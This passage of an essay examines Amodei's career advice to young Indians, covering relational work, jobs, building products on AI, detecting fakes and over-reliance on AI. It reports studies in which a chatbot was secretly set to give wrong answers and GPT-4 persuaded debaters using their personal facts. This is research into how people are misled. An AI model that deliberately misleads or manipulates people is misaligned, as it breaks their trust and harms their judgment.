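It is less clear whether employers pay for such skills. Deming says in The Context Window's *Management skills are real and measurable* that management skills are "seriously underpriced by the labor market". If he is right, companies pay good managers less than they are worth.

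### Agents that maintain relationships

Amodei said that Indian IT companies could rely on their relationships with clients. Kamath doubted that relationships would protect anyone for long. He said he already used AI to handle some of his own, and he didn't think it far-fetched that agents would one day maintain most conversations and relationships. Amodei answered that somewhere along the chain of companies "you have to deal with people".

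Kamath's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. People could remain only as consumers at the end of the chain, while agents do all the buying and selling between companies, which is where Indian IT firms work.

Deming offers a stronger reply on The Context Window. He argues that a relationship is more than a transcript, and that an AI model's memory of a chat doesn't compare with one person's mental model of another. He is probably right about colleagues who have worked together for ten years. But Amodei told Kamath about a co-founder who gave Claude his diary and asked for comments. Claude suggested other fears he might have but hadn't written down, and was mostly right. Kamath also said that Claude sometimes surprised him by how well it knew him.

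Experiments have also shown that AI can do a good deal of relational work:

- In counselling, Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College ran a trial in 2025 with 210 adults, some of whom used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks while the others waited. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among users who had depression.
- In persuasion, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against a person or GPT-4. When the model knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases that weren't ties.
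- In customer service, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed about 5,000 support workers. Those who had an AI tool suggesting replies solved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most.

None of these experiments shows that customers prefer AI. The Therabot trial compared the chatbot with no treatment, not with a therapist, and staff monitored the conversations for safety. The debaters were strangers who would never meet again, so they had no relationship to protect. The customer service result is the most worrying for someone who hopes to build a career on being good with people. The tool had learned from conversations and passed on the best workers' habits to newcomers, so skill with people may partly consist of phrases that a machine can copy.

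Together, these results suggest that requiring good conversation no longer protects much work from automation. The remaining protection is customers' wish to deal with a person, which may be strong in a hospice and weak in a call centre.

Amodei conceded most of this when he said that AI might eventually surpass most humans even in robotics and the human touch. He added that AI might help people build better robots, so progress in software could shorten the time before physical work is automated. His answer to Kamath was to take things one step at a time and adapt to what AI does today. That is sensible for a company, which can change its plans every year, but harder to follow for a student choosing a five-year degree.

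### Chips and traditional engineering

Amodei also suggested the semiconductor industry, for its physical side and its "more traditional engineering". American figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics allow a comparison with software and with care work:

| Occupation | Median pay in 2024 | Projected change in jobs, 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware engineers | $155,000 | +7% |
| Software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers | $131,000 | +15% |
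| Electrical and electronics engineers | $119,000 | +7% |
| Mechanical engineers | $102,000 | +9% |
| Management analysts, including consultants | $101,000 | +9% |
| Registered nurses | $94,000 | +5% |
| Radiologic and MRI technologists | $79,000 | +5% |
| Mental health and addiction counsellors | $59,000 | +17% |
| Home health and personal care aides | $35,000 | +17% |

Hardware engineers earn more than software developers, which supports Amodei's advice, but the Bureau expects software jobs to grow faster. Its forecasts may not fully account for coding agents, so the pay figures are more reliable than the growth figures.

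Traditional engineering is also less physical than it sounds. Chip designers work on screens, describe circuits in specialised programming languages, and test them in simulators. The same conditions made coding easy to automate. Running a chip factory is different, because a batch of chips takes months to make and an error can ruin it. This difference matters for Indian students, because India has many more jobs designing chips than making them. Someone who wants protection from AI would do better to learn how factories, power systems or machines behave when they go wrong than to take another job done on a screen.

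### Building a product on AI

When Amodei recommended building on AI, Kamath brought up his friends at Harvey, a legal AI company that built its product on OpenAI's models and didn't know whether OpenAI could easily do the same thing itself. The most promising moat Amodei described is knowledge of a trade.

Jeff Chang, who appears in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, has this kind of knowledge. He spent ten years as an emergency radiologist, reading 150 to 200 imaging studies a night, before he started Rad AI in 2018. The company's software writes the conclusions of radiology reports and saves radiologists close to an hour a shift. Chang knew which part of the job was tedious and which part doctors would refuse to give up. A 22-year-old programmer could probably copy the software in 2026 but would struggle to get a hospital to buy it.

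His example is also hard for Kamath's audience to copy, because Chang's advantage took a decade of practice and most 25-year-olds have nothing like it. They can look for a partner with that kind of experience, or start with a trade they know from family or a first job. For example, a student whose parents run a pharmacy in Bangalore knows more about its stock problems than anyone at Anthropic.

### Whether care work can make anyone rich

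Kamath wanted a "capitalistic win" within ten years and no physical interface, and care work meets neither condition. The two occupations in the table with the fastest projected growth also have the lowest pay, although home care relies heavily on both human contact and physical work. Being hard for AI to do doesn't make a job well paid if many people can do it and the customers have little money.

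Radiologists earn so much partly because few people can become one. The United States has fewer than 1,500 training places a year, and the training takes five or six years after four years of medical school. Someone who started medical school at 25 would finish training at about 35, at the end of Kamath's decade.

Hours also limit earnings. A therapist who sees clients for 25 hours a week, 46 weeks a year, at $100 an hour brings in $115,000 before expenses, and AI can't add many client hours to the week. A small software company with 10,000 customers paying $20 a month takes in $2.4 million a year. But most new companies never get near that, and about half of new American businesses close within five years, so the typical founder may well earn less than the therapist.

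AI could raise or lower care workers' pay. If it makes other things cheaper, families will have more to spend on nurses and carers, and wages may rise. But many people who lose office jobs will look for care work, which could push wages down. Nurses and other licensed workers would face this competition later than workers in jobs that need no license.

Amodei's two main suggestions therefore suit different people. Human-centred work, especially if it requires a licence and has a physical component, is a reasonable choice for someone who wants a steady income and likes the work. Building on AI answers Kamath's question, but only for someone who could recover if it failed.

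## What critical thinking means here, and whether it can be learned

Critical thinking is the one part of Amodei's advice that applies equally to a nurse and a software founder. He suggested it might matter more to success than anything else, but almost all of his explanation in The Singju Post's transcript is about not getting fooled by fakes and scams. He said this danger was one reason Anthropic doesn't make models that generate images or video. He hoped regulation would remove some of the fakes, but told young people to assume it wouldn't.

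Amodei described critical thinking to Kamath more as a way for people to protect themselves than as a skill that employers pay for, though he may believe it is both. News coverage made his advice sound broader. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's career advice for young Indians* reduced it to three pillars: building on AI, working in its supply chain and, "above all", critical thinking. Listed beside two suggestions about where to work, critical thinking looks like a job skill.

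### One name for different skills

People use "critical thinking" for at least three skills: avoiding deception, reasoning well in general, and checking an AI's work. The clothes shop from earlier sections needs all three. When a customer asks for a refund and sends a photograph of a torn jacket, someone has to judge whether AI made the picture. Someone also has to work out whether a 30-day refund limit saves enough money to justify the customers it loses. And when Claude has written the refund page, someone has to notice that it wrongly accepts claims on day 31.

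General reasoning is the hardest to define. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) of Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University define it by a list that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues drew up for teachers: recalling facts, understanding them, applying them to new problems, breaking a problem into parts, combining ideas, and judging the result. Lee and colleagues admit that other scholars define it differently.

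Being good at one of these skills doesn't make a person good at the others. The shop can settle the torn jacket case by asking the customer to send the jacket back, without knowing anything about AI images. Checking where the refund page came from doesn't help, because the shop already knows that Claude wrote it. Someone who knows what the rule should be has to read the page.

### How well people recognise fakes

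Most people do only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-made material. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted sets of 20 pictures into real photographs and AI images. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pavão chose difficult pictures, and people spent only about seven seconds on each, so they might do better with easier ones or more time. Repeated attempts helped only a little.

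Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* (2026), a November study of video, did a little better, at 60% overall. Their accuracy depended on how AI had made the clip:

| Type of clip | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| AI animated a still image | 79% |
| Real footage | 64% |
| AI extended the picture beyond its original edges | 49% |
| AI made the whole clip from a written description | 43% |

Viewers thought that more than half of the AI clips made from a description were real, and that about half of the genuine footage of natural scenery was made by AI.

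AI-generated voices and text are no easier to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, and another in which, after a five-minute conversation, they mistook text from GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time. Fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to detect than fake sound or text alone.

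*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of this kind. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers had no confidence that people did better than chance. The rest had only 336 participants in total and found accuracy of 54% to 78%. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes research in which participants markedly overrated their ability to recognise AI content.

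Training people to look more closely helps somewhat. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) describes an experiment in which people became better at spotting AI-made faces after learning about their typical flaws. But those flaws came from one family of image generators, and newer generators may not produce them. Accuracy also tends to fall towards chance as the fakes improve. Relying on how natural a face looks can even mislead people, since they judge some AI faces to be human more often than real ones, according to research cited in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026).

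### Why checking the source works better

Viewers learn little about whether a video is fake by looking at it. Suppose one in ten of the videos a person sees is a fake made from a written description, and the person judges them as well as the viewers in *Synthetic Realities* did. Out of 1,000 videos, they would suspect 43 of the 100 fakes and 324 of the 900 real ones. About 12% of the videos they suspected would be fake, compared with 9% of the videos they trusted, and both figures are close to the 10% of all the videos that are fake.

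Someone who fakes a picture controls everything in it and can keep generating new versions until one looks right, but they usually don't control what other people have published about the supposed source. Professional fact-checkers take advantage of this with a method called lateral reading. They leave an unfamiliar page rather than study it, and open new tabs to find out what others say about whoever is behind it.

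Lateral reading can't help with an anonymous clip that nobody else has written about, and it will work less well if scammers use AI to fill search results with fake reviews and fake news sites. But it still works when image generators improve.

### A job offer by video call

Suppose Meera, a 23-year-old graduate in Bangalore, hears from a recruiter at a large software company. She has a half-hour video call with someone who looks and sounds like the company's head of engineering, whose talks she has watched online. An hour later she receives an offer letter. To accept, she must send a scan of her identity card and a refundable 15,000-rupee deposit for a laptop by midnight.

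Meera could try to remember whether the man's face ever blurred or his lips moved oddly. But a bad connection can cause both, and a good fake may show neither. She would do better to sort her evidence by who controls it:

| Evidence | Who controls it | How much it tells her |
|---|---|---|
| The face and voice on the call | The caller | Little, because the online talks give a scammer plenty to copy |
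| The letter and its logo | The caller | Almost nothing |
| The recruiter's email address | The caller, within limits | A wrong address is a bad sign, but a convincing one may differ by a single letter |
| The jobs page on the company's own website | The company | A fair amount, though companies don't advertise every job |
| A reply from the company's personnel department | The company | The most |

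So she finds the company's website through a search, rings the number on it, and asks whether the recruiter works there and whether the company has made her an offer. She doesn't ring the number in the letter, because a scammer could answer it. She also searches for the company's name with "fake job offer", in case other applicants have had the same call. She sends neither the money nor the identity card until she has an answer.

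The deposit and the deadline should worry her more than anything in the video. Employers don't normally charge people for starting work, and a company that wants to hire her can wait until morning. Checking the offer takes an hour, and if it is fake, she saves 15,000 rupees and keeps a stranger from borrowing money in her name. A small start-up may have no personnel department to ring, in which case she would need another independent way to check, such as a friend who knows somebody working there.

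None of this takes unusual intelligence, and Meera could learn it in an afternoon. That counts against Amodei's suggestion that street smarts may matter most to success. Avoiding scams protects what a person already has, but employers won't pay much extra for a skill that almost anyone can pick up. His claim is more plausible for the judgment that Anthropic's managers now look for when hiring, which includes knowing when an AI has made a mistake.

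### Trusting the AI's answer

People seem to check an AI's work less when they trust it more. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of that use. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds of thinking critically. A 60% chance at one level of confidence would correspond to about a 43% chance at the next level up. Participants' confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with more critical thinking, but less strongly.

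The reasons people gave were often practical. One sales representative had to meet a daily quota and had no time to think about the results. Fifty-eight people said they had trouble checking the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject.

The survey can't show that AI weakens anyone's thinking, because it relied on people's own accounts at a single point in time. Some respondents may also have checked the AI's work less on tasks where it was reliable, which would be sensible.

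In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) directly tested people's reliance on AI in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the tempting answer to some puzzles, chosen at random.

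In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

People relied on the advice less when mistakes had consequences. In another of the experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20%. They received the rewards and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

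*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the AI's advice was mostly wrong. When no money was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, and they almost stopped saying they didn't know. Some had evidently given up answers they could have reached alone. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected the problem here too.

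These experiments make reliance on AI look more foolish than it usually is. By Shaw and Nave's figures, access to the chatbot would raise people's scores if its answers were right more than about 36% of the time, and current models do much better than that on short puzzles. For most everyday questions, accepting a good model's answer is reasonable.

Being more suspicious doesn't help somebody whose job is to check the AI unless they can tell which answers deserve suspicion. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 95% are right. A checker who behaved like the participants in the first experiment would reject about 10 of the 50 wrong answers, but also about 69 of the 950 right ones. Checkers would probably adjust to an AI that was wrong so rarely, but they would still need to tell which answers were wrong.

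Seeing an AI's answer may make it harder to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a May 2026 study, looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw the model's two candidate answers did much better than unaided people when the model was right, but not noticeably better when it was wrong. Others answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. They showed less sign of over-relying on the model, but scored 25 percentage points lower on the questions it had got right.

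### Whether schools can teach it

Schools can teach people to judge sources, though a single lesson may not be enough. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 studies with 17,120 participants. Training raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations on average, enough to lift a typical student above about 66% of untrained students. Training in lateral reading had the largest average effect, at 0.55. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small loss to a very large gain. Almost all the studies took place in Western countries.

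The most useful trial for Kamath's audience took place in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (*Countering Misinformation Early*, 2025) worked with a state government agency to teach teenagers about false health claims. Such claims were widely believed, and 55% of the pupils who didn't take the course thought exorcism could cure snake bites. The trial covered 583 villages and about 13,500 pupils. Pupils in some villages took four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between, while those in the other villages took English lessons.

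Pupils who took the course became better at telling true claims from false ones, by 0.32 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained four months later. Although the classes had covered only health, the pupils were also better at judging political news, by 0.31 standard deviations, and their parents improved too.

Shorter courses have done worse. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan ran an experiment with 1,224 people in India during the 2019 elections and found that an hour of in-person training had no detectable effect. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested two brief lessons on 2,666 adults in Germany. The gains were small and no longer detectable after two weeks. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, American pupils who practised lateral reading in class improved significantly, so the method probably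 works if people get enough practice.

The political news result in Bihar is good evidence that part of critical thinking carries over from one subject to another. That part is probably the habit of asking who is making a claim and how they would know, which works in any field. Meera can check a bank or a landlord the same way she checks an employer, by ringing back on a number she found independently.

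Judging the claim itself is different because it depends on knowing the subject. Fendt and colleagues note that readers who already know a subject find it easier to spot bias and false information, and the workers who couldn't inspect the AI's answers lacked that knowledge. Meera can't tell whether a bridge design is safe through general scepticism alone. The trials measured how well people judged claims and sources, so they are weak evidence that a course can teach the general reasoning employers want.

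### Whether the advice helps anyone choose a course

Almost every student hears that they should think critically, and departments of law, history, physics and philosophy all promise to teach it. Even if Amodei is right about how much critical thinking matters, his advice does little to help a student choose between physics and law.

The advice is more useful to someone who has chosen a subject and is deciding how to study it. The evidence on checking suggests learning at least one field well enough to notice a wrong answer, which takes longer than a course on thinking skills. It also suggests trying a problem before asking AI. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) argues that handing work to AI does harm mainly when people do it before forming their own understanding or position.

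An accounting student, for instance, could work out the tax a company owes, write down the answer and how sure they are, and only then ask Claude. If the two answers differ, the student looks up the rule and records who was wrong. After fifty problems, the student would know more about tax and have a fair idea of where Claude makes mistakes. This exercise copies the immediate feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject bad advice.

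Amodei does something similar. When Kamath asked which human skill AI was killing, he replied that he still did sums in his head, such as working out revenue from what each user pays, because this was more integrated into his thinking than using a calculator. He added that people can still learn something even if AI will always be better at it.

Wanting to learn critical thinking might also be a small reason to choose subjects in which students soon find out that they were wrong. A laboratory experiment fails or a set of accounts doesn't balance, whereas an essay may come back weeks later with a vague comment. But quick, clear feedback also made coding easy for AI to learn, so the subjects that train judgment fastest may be among the first that AI takes over.
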